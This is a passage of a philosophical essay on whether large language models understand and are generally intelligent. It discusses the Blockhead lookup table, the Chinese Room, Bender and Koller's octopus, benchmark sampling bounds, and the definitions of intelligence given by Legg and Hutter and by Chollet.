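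McDermott is more optimistic about what the size argument excludes. He thinks nobody has realistically proposed a way to shrink the table to a feasible size without doing serious research on language and knowledge. He had in mind simple chatbots with scripted replies, and he was surely right about those. But he was writing in 2013, before anyone had trained a network on trillions of tokens. Developers have since built systems of feasible size that converse well, without first working out how to program knowledge and reasoning. Whether the training produced understanding is still disputed.

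Block also has a reply to anyone who repairs the definition by requiring that an intelligent system not need impossibly large resources. That condition concerns how the system works, so whoever adds it has conceded that outputs alone are not enough. The concession is real but small, because we can know without inspecting a machine that it doesn't contain more entries than there are atoms in the universe.

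### Maudlin's answer in 2026

The lookup table came up again in replies to the 2026 *Nature* paper by Chen and colleagues, which started from an informal definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. In the comments on Daily Nous, the philosopher Tim Maudlin replied that this definition fails immediately, because a large enough lookup table could handle any task that consists of typed inputs and outputs, even though only its programmers would be intelligent.

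Another commenter asked Maudlin whether any system that worked very differently from us could perform so well that he would count it as intelligent on its performance alone. He answered, "Just on the basis of the output? No, of course not." He called the objection that the table would be larger than the visible universe "true but beside the point". Once we know that an unintelligent system could produce the behavior, it is an open question how large such a system has to be.

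This is a correct reply to a definition, but it leaves out too much as a reply to someone who treats performance as evidence. The size an unintelligent system would need matters a great deal to that person, even though it may be an open question. If every unintelligent way of producing some behavior needed more matter than the universe contains, seeing that behavior would be excellent evidence of intelligence. Maudlin himself thinks we should use all the available information when we infer intelligence from behavior, including how a system came about. That information also includes the system's size.

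Maudlin also offers language models as proof that an unintelligent system with generally good outputs can be much smaller than the universe. This assumes that language models are unintelligent, which Chen and colleagues deny. Maudlin therefore needs a separate reason to think they are unintelligent, and the table can't provide one.

### Mimicry and the Microsoft study

Grzankowski applies Block's argument to GPT-4. He objects to the Microsoft team's use of tests designed for people, and he also argues that the team's method can't distinguish intelligence from mimicry. He thinks almost everyone agrees that a system could imitate intelligent behavior without being intelligent. He points to Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. It performed extremely well, but people don't consider it intelligent, and Grzankowski asks why GPT-4 should be different.

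The comparison with Deep Blue establishes less than he wants. Deep Blue reached the top level in chess, a game long associated with intellect, by searching huge numbers of positions, but it could do nothing else. This shows that excellence at one task is poor evidence of general intelligence, which Bubeck's team at Microsoft would have accepted. They tested GPT-4 on law, poetry, coding and much else precisely because a specialized machine would fail such a mixture.

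Grzankowski suggests that if programmers could prepare Blockhead for Turing's test, they could also prepare it for a "Bubeck Test" made up of the tasks in the Microsoft paper. He anticipates the reply that GPT-4 is flexible in a way that Blockhead is not, since the Microsoft team gave it tasks that no script could have covered. For example, a memorized drawing would not have helped GPT-4 place the unicorn's horn.

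He grants the flexibility but denies that it's enough. In his view, one kind of mimic follows a script, and another responds to symbols without being guided by what they mean. He thinks an octopus would be the second kind if it eavesdropped on telegraph messages and learned to send plausible replies from their statistical patterns alone. The man in John Searle's Chinese Room, who answers in a language he doesn't know by following written instructions, is both kinds. Off-script prompts can expose the first kind but perhaps not the second.

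How much this damages the study depends on which mimics are realistic. Researchers can tell two processes apart without examining the system's internals if the processes would give different answers on some test. Grzankowski makes this point about Clever Hans, the horse whose apparent arithmetic investigators explained by changing who asked the questions. Questioning cannot separate processes that would give the same answers on every possible test, and Blockhead is designed to be such a case. Grzankowski's claim that black-box methods are the wrong ones is therefore strongest against a perfect mimic, and much weaker against one that would eventually answer differently. The Microsoft team's more ordinary failing was that it did not say which mimic a prompt was supposed to exclude, apart from a few cases like the horn.

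### How people and models rate the news

Thought experiments can't show how often matching answers come from different processes. Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025), in *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, looked for such a case in ratings of news sources. They gave six language models, including GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick, the homepage text of 2,286 news outlets and asked whether each outlet was reliable. NewsGuard, a company whose experts assess outlets by published standards, had rated 1,188 of the outlets reliable and 1,098 unreliable.

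The models agreed with NewsGuard on 85% to 97% of the unreliable outlets. They did less well on the reliable ones. GPT-4o mini wrongly rejected 32% of these, and Llama 4 Maverick 35%. Among the outlets NewsGuard considered reliable, the models rejected right-leaning ones more often than others.

The most telling result came when the researchers gave the models nothing but each outlet's web address. They measured agreement with an F1-score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both false alarms and misses:

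| Model | Homepage text | Web address only |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.79 | 0.77 |

GPT-4o mini did almost as well without the homepage as with it. NewsGuard's experts look into matters such as an outlet's ownership and how it corrects mistakes. Given only an outlet's address, the models mostly matched the experts' verdicts without examining its journalism.

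It is less clear what the models were doing instead. A media scholar could also rate a famous newspaper from its name alone, and we'd call that knowledge. The address-only test shows that a model can rate outlets by reputation, or by associations with the name. It doesn't show that the model ignores the homepage when it has one, and the homepage made a noticeable difference for Gemini.

Loru and colleagues also ran an experiment with 50 non-experts in Rome. The participants chose five of six criteria for judging a news site, ranked them, looked at the homepage and up to two articles, and gave a verdict. Software agents running on Gemini 2.0 Flash followed the same steps. Both could assess 27 of the Italian outlets. Both groups nearly always ranked factual accuracy first, but the agents put openness about ownership in the top three, while people rarely chose it and cared more about professional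 writing and manipulative language.

In this part of the study, the participants and the models often disagreed. The agents rejected 77% of the outlets that the participants had judged reliable, and the participants' verdicts had no meaningful relation to NewsGuard's. The matching answers were between models and experts, and the researchers did not put the experts through the experiment. The results therefore do not show that people and models reach the same verdicts for different reasons.

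Loru and colleagues suggest that the models may rely on associations between words instead of reasoning about evidence, but they infer this from the models' ratings, rankings and chosen keywords, which are all outputs. Similar experiments that researchers describe in Scientific American have the same limitation. When models and people reached similar conclusions about headlines, the models' justifications reflected patterns in language, while people referred to facts and past events. But a justification is also output, and may not describe how the model reached its conclusion. These experiments are good evidence that models can agree with experts without following the experts' procedure, but much weaker evidence about what the models do instead.

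### Pigeons that sort photographs

Animal psychologists faced the same problem long before language models existed. In 1964 Richard Herrnstein and Donald Loveland showed five pigeons more than 1,200 color slides, about 80 in each session. Roughly half the slides contained at least one person. The people differed in age, clothing, posture and position, and objects sometimes hid part of them. The pigeons could earn food by pecking a key when a slide showed a person.

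Herrnstein, Loveland and Cable (1976) recall that the pigeons learned rapidly and well to pick out slides showing people. They also succeeded with new pictures, so they had not just memorized which slides led to food. Herrnstein and Loveland looked for a simple giveaway, such as a color difference between the two sets of slides, and did not find one. On this task a pigeon gives much the same answers as a person would, but few people would conclude that it knows what a person is.

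The original experiment did not show which features the birds were using. In a later version, researchers trained four pigeons on 80 pictures, rewarding two for pecking at pictures with people and two for pecking at pictures without people. All four could sort new color pictures. The researchers then cut the pictures into tiny squares, too small to hold a face, and shuffled them. Most of the birds could still sort scrambled versions of pictures they knew, apparently by recognizing specks of color, but they did badly when the scrambled pictures were new.

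Next, the researchers pasted people onto backgrounds that the birds had learned to recognize as having no people. For the two birds trained to peck at people, the person affected their pecking more than the familiar background did. This was not true of the other two. With only two birds in each group, the exact contrast deserves little weight, but it is an example of similar scores with different causes. The researchers found this difference by changing the pictures and counting pecks, which suggests that finding such differences doesn't always require looking inside the system.

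The pigeons and the news ratings are also limited as evidence about GPT-4 because each answer was a choice between two options, and many different processes can get a two-way choice right most of the time. Far fewer could produce a correct new proof or a working program several hundred lines long. A critic who cites the pigeons to argue that a model capable of those things lacks understanding still has to describe a process that could do them without understanding.

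## What counts as understanding

Suppose a language model is asked why ice floats and correctly answers that water expands when it freezes, which makes ice less dense than liquid water. People who agree on everything the model does may still disagree about whether it understands why ice floats, because they mean different things by "understand".

| Account | What understanding why ice floats consists in | What would count as evidence |
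|---|---|---|
| Ability | Reliably answering and explaining questions about floating | Good answers to a large random sample of such questions |
| Reference | Knowing what "ice" and "water" stand for | Picking out ice from other things, or the right kind of link between the word and real ice |
| Causal model | Having an internal model of how freezing changes density and how density decides what floats | Correct predictions about altered cases, and signs of such a model inside the system |
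| Consciousness | Having some relevant experience as well | Unclear, since nobody has an accepted measure of experience |

### Answering questions well

The ability account suits benchmarks best because it treats giving good answers as understanding itself, not as a symptom of it. In *Understanding Understanding*, the computer scientists Leyton-Brown and Shoham (2024) turn this account into a mathematical definition. They start from the observation that understanding is always of some subject, such as arithmetic, magnetism or Buddhism. They call this subject the scope, and define it by a set of questions and a probability distribution over them, which gives the chance that an examiner draws each one. A scoring rule $S$ gives every answer a mark from 0 to 1. "I don't know" is allowed, and would earn a very low mark as a reply to $1 + 1$ but a high one as a reply to whether P equals NP, which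 is an open problem.

A system understands the scope if it meets two conditions:

$$\mathbb{E}_{q \sim \Delta}\big[S(q, \text{ans}(q))\big] \ge PG$$

$$P_{q \sim \Delta}\big(S(q, \text{ans}(q)) = 0\big) \le RID$$

Here $q$ is a question drawn from the distribution $\Delta$, and $\text{ans}(q)$ is the system's answer. $PG$ is the passing grade for the average mark, for example 0.7. $RID$ is the highest acceptable probability of a "ridiculous" answer, meaning one that scores zero. For example, requiring a 95% chance of no ridiculous answers in 100 questions sets $RID$ at about one in 2,000.

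An ordinary exam requires only a passing grade. Suppose the subject is what floats and why. A student who slightly misjudges how much of an iceberg is under water loses a few marks. A student who says that iron floats once it is cold enough makes a mistake that good marks elsewhere don't make up for. Leyton-Brown and Shoham still allow a few answers like the second, partly because people who clearly understand a subject have occasional lapses.

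Following the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, they hold that a concept's meaning lies entirely in its observable consequences. If everything a system does fits the claim that it understands, they think looking inside it adds nothing. Their definition would therefore credit a lookup table that covered the whole scope with understanding. Anyone who agrees with Block about such tables has to reject the definition, but could still use it as a test.

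### How many questions are enough

Nobody can ask every question in a large scope, so an examiner has to rely on a random sample. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, limits how misleading the sample can be. If $\hat{s}$ is the average mark on $n$ independently drawn questions and $s$ is the true average over the whole scope, then

$$P(|\hat{s} - s| \ge \varepsilon) \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

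To estimate the average within 0.05 with 95% confidence, set $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and make the right-hand side equal to 0.05:

$$n = \frac{\ln(2/0.05)}{2 \times 0.05^2} = \frac{3.689}{0.005} \approx 738$$

If a model averages 0.78 on 738 random questions, its true average is very probably at least 0.73, which is above a passing grade of 0.7. A model that averages 0.72 needs a longer test. Halving the margin of error requires four times as many questions, or about 2,950. A test of 738 questions has the same margin of error whether the scope contains a million questions or infinitely many.

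Ridiculous answers take far more questions to rule out because they are rare. A model that gives none in 738 questions could still give one in every 250 or so. An examiner who wants 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 2,000 needs nearly 6,000 questions with no ridiculous answers. Leyton-Brown and Shoham suggest 10,000 as a rule of thumb. If people mark the answers at $10 each, that costs $100,000, and the examiner has to pay again whenever the developer retrains the model.

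These guarantees cover only the distribution that the examiner sampled. If the questions about floating come from school textbooks, a good result supports a conclusion about textbook questions but not about Titan, a moon of Saturn with lakes of mostly liquid methane, in which water ice would sink. An average can also hide a gap inside the scope. If 1% of the questions are about unusual liquids and the model scores close to zero on them, its average falls by only about 0.01. The limit on ridiculous answers exposes this gap only if the examiner gives the answers about unusual liquids zero rather than a low mark.

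Explanations can reduce the number of questions a test needs. If a model's explanation is to compare the density of the solid with that of the liquid, that procedure covers many questions, and Leyton-Brown and Shoham would give the model credit for all of them. In their example, a procedure covers half the scope, so estimating the average equally well takes only a quarter as many questions, all about the other half. The explanation has to be a definite procedure, such as a formula or a program, because a fluent paragraph may be worthless.

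This saving assumes that the model really used the procedure and that it would apply it reliably to every question the procedure covers. Leyton-Brown and Shoham admit that this is optimistic, and models sometimes state a rule correctly and then misapply it. The first assumption is also about how the model got its answer, which was not supposed to matter. Leyton-Brown and Shoham could treat both assumptions as predictions about future answers, but an examiner would then have to check them with more questions, and much of the saving would disappear.

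Leyton-Brown and Shoham concluded in 2024 that no language model understood any non-trivial subject. They illustrated this with a ChatGPT session from November 2023. Asked which of two events began first in a puzzle that didn't give enough information to tell, ChatGPT confidently gave one order and then, when challenged, another. They described such failures as common but did not report a test of the kind they recommend. Models have improved greatly since then, so the verdict would need a new test, though their definition of understanding doesn't depend on that verdict.

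### The Chinese Room

By the late 1970s, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, some AI researchers claimed that computers already understood some natural language. Roger Schank's group at Yale, for example, developed programs that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man gets a burnt hamburger and storms out of the restaurant without paying. A program could answer that he didn't eat it, although the story doesn't include this detail.

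Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, replied with a thought experiment. He imagines that he is locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he can't read, and a set of rules in English for matching Chinese symbols to one another by their shapes. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. He follows the rules and passes back symbols that, unknown to him, are answers as good as a native speaker's. If someone asks why ice floats, he sends out a faultless explanation without knowing that it is about ice. The argument can be put like this:

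1. A person who knows no Chinese could run any program for answering questions in Chinese by following its rules.
2. That person would not understand the questions or the answers.
3. A computer running the same program has nothing relevant to understanding that the person lacks.
4. So running a program is not enough for understanding, however good the answers are.

Searle's conclusion is broader than Block's because it covers every program, not only very simple ones like the lookup table. He agrees that machines can think, since he counts brains as machines. But he thinks a machine would need causal powers equal to the brain's, and that a program alone can't supply them. He says he understands stories well in English, less well in French, still less in German, and not at all in Chinese. So he accepts that understanding comes in degrees, but he puts a computer's understanding at zero.

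The best-known answer to the Chinese room argument is the systems reply. It holds that the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rules, the stored symbols and the scratch paper, and that the whole system understands Chinese. The man doesn't have to understand Chinese for this to be true, just as a person can understand why ice floats even though no single brain cell does.

Searle responds by having the man memorize everything and do all the work in his head. The system is now entirely inside him, and he still doesn't understand Chinese, so Searle concludes that the system doesn't either. This assumes that a person understands whatever any part of him understands, which a defender of the systems reply has no reason to grant. Searle also considers the suggestion that the man now contains two subsystems, one for English and one for Chinese. He answers that the Chinese one knows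 only that "squiggle squiggle" comes before "squoggle squoggle", but whether it knows more than that is the point in dispute.

Intuitions about the memorized version are also hard to trust. A model the size of the largest Llama 2 does roughly 140 billion multiplications and additions to produce one token. At one operation per second, the man would need more than 4,000 years per token. That doesn't make the case impossible in principle, but it is very different from a man shuffling cards in a room.

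Searle is right that the systems reply gives no reason to think the system understands, apart from its good answers. He was asking whether good answers are enough, so the reply doesn't show that the system understands, although his Chinese Room argument doesn't prove that programs can't.

### The octopus on the cable

The eavesdropping octopus that Grzankowski mentions comes from a 2020 paper by the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. It listens in on two English speakers who exchange messages through an underwater cable. It knows no English and has never seen the things they talk about. It might learn to send a decent explanation of why ice floats, but it couldn't pick out the ice if someone showed it an ice cube, a glass marble and a lump of sugar. In premises:

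1. The octopus learns only which signals tend to go with which.
2. What a signal means depends on its relation to something outside the signals, such as ice.
3. Patterns among the signals don't reveal that relation.
4. So the octopus can't learn what the signals mean.
5. A language model trained only on text is in the same position, so it can't learn what words mean.

This argument is about what a system can learn from text, so it applies to fewer systems than Searle's does. Many current models also learn from images, and step 5 as it stands doesn't cover them. A defender could say that image files are just more patterns, but would then have to explain why the signals from a human retina are different.

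One reply is that a word's meaning comes largely from its connections with other words and ideas. Mitchell and Krakauer quote researchers who think language models capture important aspects of meaning for this reason. On this view, much of what "ice" means lies in its links with "frozen", "water", "melt", "cold" and "float", and ordinary text contains plenty of evidence about those links. If so, premise 3 is false, or at least exaggerated. The reply works well for "prime number" or "inflation", which nobody learns by having one pointed out. It works less well for "tickle", which, as Mitchell and Krakauer note, a model can use without having had the sensation. A word's connections may also fail to determine what it refers to. If another planet had a different substance that froze, melted and floated in just the same way, the same pattern of words would fit it equally well.

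Another reply is that words refer through causal links, which can run through other people. In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) point out that people talk about Plato without having met him. They add, using a case from the philosopher Saul Kripke, that someone can be completely wrong about who Gödel was and still refer to him. They therefore call the demand that a speaker be able to pick out the thing itself "an insane standard". On the causal view, a model's word "ice" refers to ice because the people who wrote its training text were writing about ice.

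*Machine understanding*, a 2026 review by Chen, Grimm and colleagues, gives the example of an image classifier that labels a photograph "class 949". The label refers to strawberries partly because of the classifier's history, since the people who labelled its training images were looking at strawberries. Chen, Grimm and colleagues also report the opposing view, that linking a label to what it refers to requires senses and a body, or an intention to communicate.

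The causal reply seems strong against the claim that models can't refer to anything, but it does much less to show that they understand. Someone who overhears the word "muon" and asks what a muon is has referred to muons while understanding nothing about them. Conversely, a child who has never seen ice could learn in school why it floats, yet might not recognize a piece of it. So even if the octopus argument and the replies to it settle whether a model can refer to ice, they don't settle whether it understands why ice floats.

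### Having a causal model

Mitchell and Krakauer think human understanding rests on concepts, by which they mean mental models of things, situations, events and oneself. These models include knowledge of what causes what. They let people predict, generalize, draw analogies, imagine how things might have gone, and test their ideas by intervening in the world. The models are also compact. Mitchell and Krakauer compare the growth of understanding to the move from Ptolemy's epicycles, which describe planetary motion with circles upon circles, to Kepler's ellipses and then to Newton's theory of gravity.

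In the ice example, the causal model is small. Freezing changes how the molecules pack together, the packing fixes the density, and a floating block sinks until it displaces its own weight of liquid. The fraction of the block below the surface is therefore

$$\text{fraction submerged} = \frac{\text{density of ice}}{\text{density of liquid}}$$

The fraction of floating ice that lies below the surface equals the density of the ice divided by the density of the liquid. In fresh water this is $917/1000$, or about 92%. In seawater, with a density of about 1,025 kg/m³, it is about 89%, so the ice floats slightly higher. In ethanol, with a density of about 789 kg/m³, the ratio is greater than 1 and the ice sinks. Someone who understands this rule can answer all three questions, even unfamiliar ones, while someone who has only memorized that ice floats will get the ethanol question wrong.

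A supporter of the ability account would ask the same questions, so the two accounts often recommend the same tests. On the ability account, enough good answers of the right kind are understanding, while on the causal-model account they are only evidence of a causal model inside the system, which could give those answers without having one. Researchers can also look for such a model directly by examining a network's internal states. But having one isn't obviously enough for understanding. Chen, Grimm and colleagues point out that we'd hesitate to say a person understands Newton's law of gravitation if they commonly misapply it, even if a scan showed that their brain encoded it.

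Language models may be able to learn causal models even if they learn only from correlations between words. Text includes many reports of what happened when people changed something, from recipes to physics experiments, and a causal model might be the most efficient way to predict those reports well. Mitchell and Krakauer wrote in 2023 that the language models of the time largely lacked the abilities that causal models give people, though they saw limited signs of these abilities. They left open whether larger models would acquire causal concepts, or would do as well by statistical means that might deserve to count as a new, non-human kind of understanding.

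Freeborn's *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) sets a somewhat lower bar. On his account, a system understands a property of a target if it contains an adequate internal model that tracks real regularities, has a stable connection to the target, and supports reliable prediction. He thinks deep learning systems often meet this standard but fall short of scientific understanding. Their internal terms don't match those of the target, they don't explicitly derive the complicated from the simple, and they unify different cases only weakly. For example, a network might correctly predict that ice and steel ships float but use a different method for each, whereas a physicist would use one principle for both.

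### Whether understanding requires consciousness

Philosophers disagree about whether a system has to be conscious to understand anything. Chen, Grimm and colleagues quote the philosopher Stephen Turner on a mother who tells her 13-year-old daughter that she doesn't know what love is. The mother means that her daughter hasn't yet experienced love, not that she has the wrong definition of the word. Conscious imagination may matter for less emotional subjects too. Many people know that the Sun has 1.3 million times the volume of the Earth, but grasp the difference better when they see a peppercorn next to a bowling ball.

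It is much less plausible that experience is required for understanding why ice floats than for understanding love. Picturing the lattice may help a student, but a student who couldn't picture anything and still got every prediction right would surely understand why ice floats. The feeling of having understood is a poor guide, since people often have it when they are wrong. Even with love, experience might be needed only to build the right internal model, and understanding would then mean having that model.

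If understanding requires consciousness, benchmark scores are evidence that a model understands only to the extent that they are evidence that it is conscious. Researchers have no agreed way to measure consciousness, so the scores would do little to settle whether the model understands.

### Cappelen and Dever's defence

Cappelen and Dever think that most of this debate starts in the wrong place. Their own argument, which they call the Hog Argument because it goes "the whole hog", is short:

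1. ChatGPT understands questions and answers them, as anyone can observe by asking it for the capital of France.
2. Anything that does this very probably has knowledge, beliefs, intentions and goals, and can reason.
3. So ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent.

Cappelen and Dever offer this as an argument from evidence, and they deny that the right behavior is all there is to having a mind. They can therefore grant that a room or an octopus might give good answers without understanding. If we see Jones standing over a corpse with a knife, they say, the bare possibility that he is innocent is no reason to doubt his guilt. They acknowledge that a critic could still show that language models lack a specific feature that understanding requires.

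"Going Whole Hog" argues that critics too easily deny that language models have mental features. It uses the name "Game of Lacks" for the argument that a model can't have some mental feature because it lacks something else, which the critic takes to be necessary. When one such objection fails, another is usually available. The paper examines eight things that models are said to lack: a concept of truth, a link between words and the world, a body, justification for their claims, pleasure and displeasure, internal representations, intentionality of their own, and wellbeing.

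Cappelen and Dever have two standard answers to the objection that a language model lacks something understanding requires. Sometimes they argue that it isn't required, often because some people lack it too. A requirement is too strict, for example, if it implies that a dogmatic person who never updates his views has no beliefs. At other times they argue that the model does have it, perhaps in an unfamiliar form. They also often use the critic's requirement to argue that the model must meet it. Suppose Smith has confessed to a shooting, and someone objects that the murderer must have owned a gun. The sensible conclusion is that Smith owned a gun. In the same way, if talking about ice requires a link to ice, and ChatGPT clearly talks about ice, then it has that link.

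The complaint is fair, because a critic who names a missing ingredient has to show both that models lack it and that understanding requires it, and many skip one of these steps. But Cappelen and Dever can turn the argument around only if their starting observation is secure. Smith's confession is strong evidence because people rarely confess to murders they didn't commit. The corresponding evidence about ChatGPT is that hundreds of millions of users, in billions of conversations, have taken it to understand them. These judgements aren't independent. If people tend to see understanding in any fluent text, many users will make the same mistake. Mitchell and Krakauer describe such a tendency, the Eliza effect, named after the 1960s chatbot. Cappelen and Dever reply that ELIZA was rigid and narrow, while current models are flexible and sensitive to detail. That's true, but then the case for understanding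 depends much more on what the models can do under testing than on how they strike their users.

They are also too quick to dismiss failures. They call it a fallacy to treat poor performance as evidence that a system lacks mental capacities, and point out that children make strange mistakes and still have minds. But if passing a test makes understanding more probable, failing it must make understanding at least slightly less probable. The example of children shows that failure can be weak evidence against having a mind, but it may still be strong evidence against understanding a particular subject. For example, a model that repeatedly answers that cold iron floats might have many beliefs but probably doesn't understand floating.

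### Sorting the accounts

Chen, Grimm and colleagues divide the accounts into two core kinds without trying to choose between them. On ability-based accounts, understanding consists in what a system can do, and on model-based accounts it consists in what the system has inside. Either kind can add a requirement about the system's history, such as a causal link to real ice, or about its conscious experience. They also ask anyone who claims that a system understands something to specify the system and the target of understanding. A model with a web search tool is a different system from the model alone, and knowing why ice floats is a different target from knowing that it does.

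Two imaginary programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time show how accounts of understanding can differ. LOOK-UP stores past measurements and gets 83% of a test right. EQUATION uses the formula $d = \tfrac{1}{2}gt^2$, which ignores air resistance, and gets only 76%. Someone who equates understanding with the score has to say that LOOK-UP understands falling objects better. On a model-based account, EQUATION understands them better because it represents how distance depends on time. Someone with an ability-based account can reach the same conclusion by testing both programs on times that aren't in LOOK-UP's table. But this requires considering performance on new cases as well as the score, so a benchmark can rank two systems in the wrong order even if understanding is an ability.

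Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, cite this framework to explain how the same machine can count as understanding on an ability-based account but not on a model-based one. They then answer two common arguments against understanding in language models. The first is that a model can't have complex thoughts because its training objective, predicting the next token, is so simple. They reply that evolution's demands, survival and reproduction, are also simple, yet led animals to defend territories and form social bonds. The second is that failing a task shows that a model lacks the corresponding ability altogether. They reply that cognitive abilities come in degrees and vary among people too.

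Both replies seem right, but they only remove reasons to deny that language models understand. Evolution's simple demands produced barnacles as well as humans. Similarly, a model trained on a simple objective could learn why ice floats, or it could learn only which words usually follow the question "Why does ice float?"

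## What counts as general intelligence

People who call a model generally intelligent mean that it has a wide range of abilities. A system that understood why ice floats but did badly at everything else would not qualify. People measure this range in at least four ways. Some count the kinds of task the model can do. Others assess how well it achieves goals in many environments, or how efficiently it learns new skills. Psychologists often mean a statistical common factor, which appears when people who do well on one test tend to do well on others.

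Three machines show how much these notions differ. A pocket calculator beats everyone at arithmetic and a chess engine like Deep Blue beats everyone at chess, but neither can do anything else. The third, an imaginary fast learner, knows almost nothing when first switched on, not even a language, but masters any new game or puzzle after a few attempts.

| Notion | Calculator | Chess engine | Fast learner |
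|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth of tasks | Very low | Very low | Low at first |
| Achieving goals across environments | Very low | Very low | High |
| Efficiency in learning new skills | None | None | High |
| General factor in test scores | Low | Low | Low until it has studied the subjects tested |

Neither the calculator nor the chess engine is generally intelligent under any of the four notions, so anyone who thinks a language model is just a very good calculator should say the same of it. The fast learner is generally intelligent under some of the notions but not others. The same is true of language models for much the same reason, except that a language model starts with an enormous amount of knowledge.

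### Doing many kinds of task

The idea that general intelligence requires breadth is nearly as old as AI. Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, quotes a 1958 speech in which the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted machines that could handle the whole range of problems "to which the human mind has been applied". Roitblat adopts that range as the standard for AGI and adds that a machine need not solve the problems the way people do.

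Any claim about the breadth of a system's abilities depends on how we sort tasks into kinds. A calculator can do hundreds of billions of different sums, but most people would call that one task. Translating from French and translating from Spanish might be one task or two. A long list of benchmarks may therefore cover fewer kinds of task than its length suggests.

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, thinks language models have been general from the start. According to Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, he treats generality and level of ability as independent, so the first large language models could be general while barely articulate, just as calculators are narrow but superhuman. He argues that predicting the next word is a specific task, like chess, but that a model can't do it well without learning grammar and a lot about the world. Once it has learned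 these, people can ask it to do an open-ended range of things. In a 2023 essay, he and the computer scientist Peter Norvig claimed on these grounds that AGI had arrived.

People are a poor guide to general intelligence in language models, because human language is fairly separate from other mental abilities. Musser points out that people who lose their language to brain damage can still do mathematics, play chess and compose music. Agüera y Arcas replies that language and reasoning are not so cleanly separated in a language model.

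Agüera y Arcas is right that even an early language model can attempt a wider range of requests than a calculator. But ELIZA, the 1960s chatbot, also responded to anything a user typed. To count the early models as general and exclude ELIZA, he needs to require some minimum level of success on each kind of task. Generality is then no longer fully independent of level of performance, because the same model could be general by a low minimum and narrow by a higher one.

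Roitblat objects that benchmarks cover only the last part of solving a problem. People choose the problem, state it clearly, supply the training data and often refine the prompt, and much of the difficulty is in those steps. This is a good reason to doubt that high scores on well-posed questions show intelligence as broad as a human's. But Roitblat goes too far in adding that the model contributes only the adjustment of its parameters, because what matters is what the adjusted network can do. Human learning might also consist largely of adjusting connections between neurons.

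### Achieving goals in many environments

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, collected dozens of definitions of intelligence and condensed them into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." One of the definitions they collected was the 1994 statement by psychologists that the Microsoft team later used for GPT-4. Legg and Hutter thought their definition was more general because it doesn't list abilities such as planning. They treat intelligence as the effect of whatever abilities a system has, including abilities that people lack.

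They then turned the sentence into mathematics. An environment is anything that receives an agent's actions and sends back observations and rewards. In one of their examples, the environment tosses two coins each round, and the agent wins both if it correctly guesses the number of heads. With fair coins the best policy is always to guess one, which wins half the time. A cleverer agent would also notice if the coins were biased. The universal intelligence of an agent $\pi$ is

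$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

- $\mu$ is one environment, and $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
- $K(\mu)$ is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
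- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the weight of the environment in the sum, which halves with every extra bit.

These weights can rank a simple learner above a chess engine. Suppose there were only three environments, with complexities of 3, 5 and 10 bits, and the most complex was chess. A chess engine that earns the full reward at chess and nothing elsewhere scores $2^{-10}$, or about 0.001. A simple learner that earns half the reward in each of the other two environments and nothing at chess scores $0.5 \times (2^{-3} + 2^{-5})$, or about 0.078, which is 80 times as much. Legg and Hutter likewise rank Deep Blue below a very basic program that remembers which action yielded the best reward after each observation, repeats that action 90% of the time and otherwise acts at random.

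The weights come from Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. People asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 say 10. The formula $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ fits those four numbers equally well and gives 58 as the fifth, but 58 would be a wrong answer on an intelligence test. Legg and Hutter want a measure that rewards agents, on average, for expecting simple patterns.

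*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects this use of Occam's razor. Under these weights, the environments people care about, such as a hospital ward, contribute almost nothing to the sum because they take a very long program to describe. Legg and Hutter themselves wonder whether a human being would score much higher than some machine learning algorithms. The weights also depend on the programming language used to measure complexity. Legg and Hutter expect that switching between reasonable languages would change a program's length by only a small number of bits, but a 20-bit difference changes a weight by a factor of about a million.

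Nobody can calculate Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence exactly, because no general procedure finds the shortest program that simulates each environment. Legg and Hutter accept this because they were offering a definition, not a test. The definition captures why a chess engine isn't generally intelligent, but it doesn't provide a way to determine whether a particular language model is.

### Learning new skills efficiently

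In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, the AI researcher François Chollet (2019) defines a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires skills over a range of tasks, given what it knew at the start, how much practice it had and how far the tasks differ from that practice. He thinks skill itself is the wrong thing to measure. By his definition, if two systems start with the same knowledge and practice the same new tasks for the same time, the more intelligent one ends up better at them.

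François Chollet argues that developers can give a system skill without giving it intelligence. They can program the answers in, in which case the intelligence was theirs, or they can supply so much practice that the system has met something close to every case. His example is OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2 for the equivalent of 45,000 years and beat top human players. It learned only a restricted version of the game, with 16 of more than 100 characters. When OpenAI let the public play against it, players who weren't champions found reliable ways to beat it within days.

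Chollet traces the mistake to chess. In the 1970s, researchers thought that playing chess well would require planning, learning and several other general abilities. It does require them in people, but the engineers who built Deep Blue found a shortcut that was useless for anything else. A machine can therefore play chess well without having those general abilities.

How a language model got its scores matters a great deal under Chollet's definition. The largest Llama 2 learned from 2 trillion tokens, or roughly 1.5 trillion words. A person reading 250 words a minute without a break would need more than 11,000 years to read that much. Joscha Bach, another AI researcher whom Musser quotes, says that a truly intelligent machine would have read far less than people have and would still learn and reason better.

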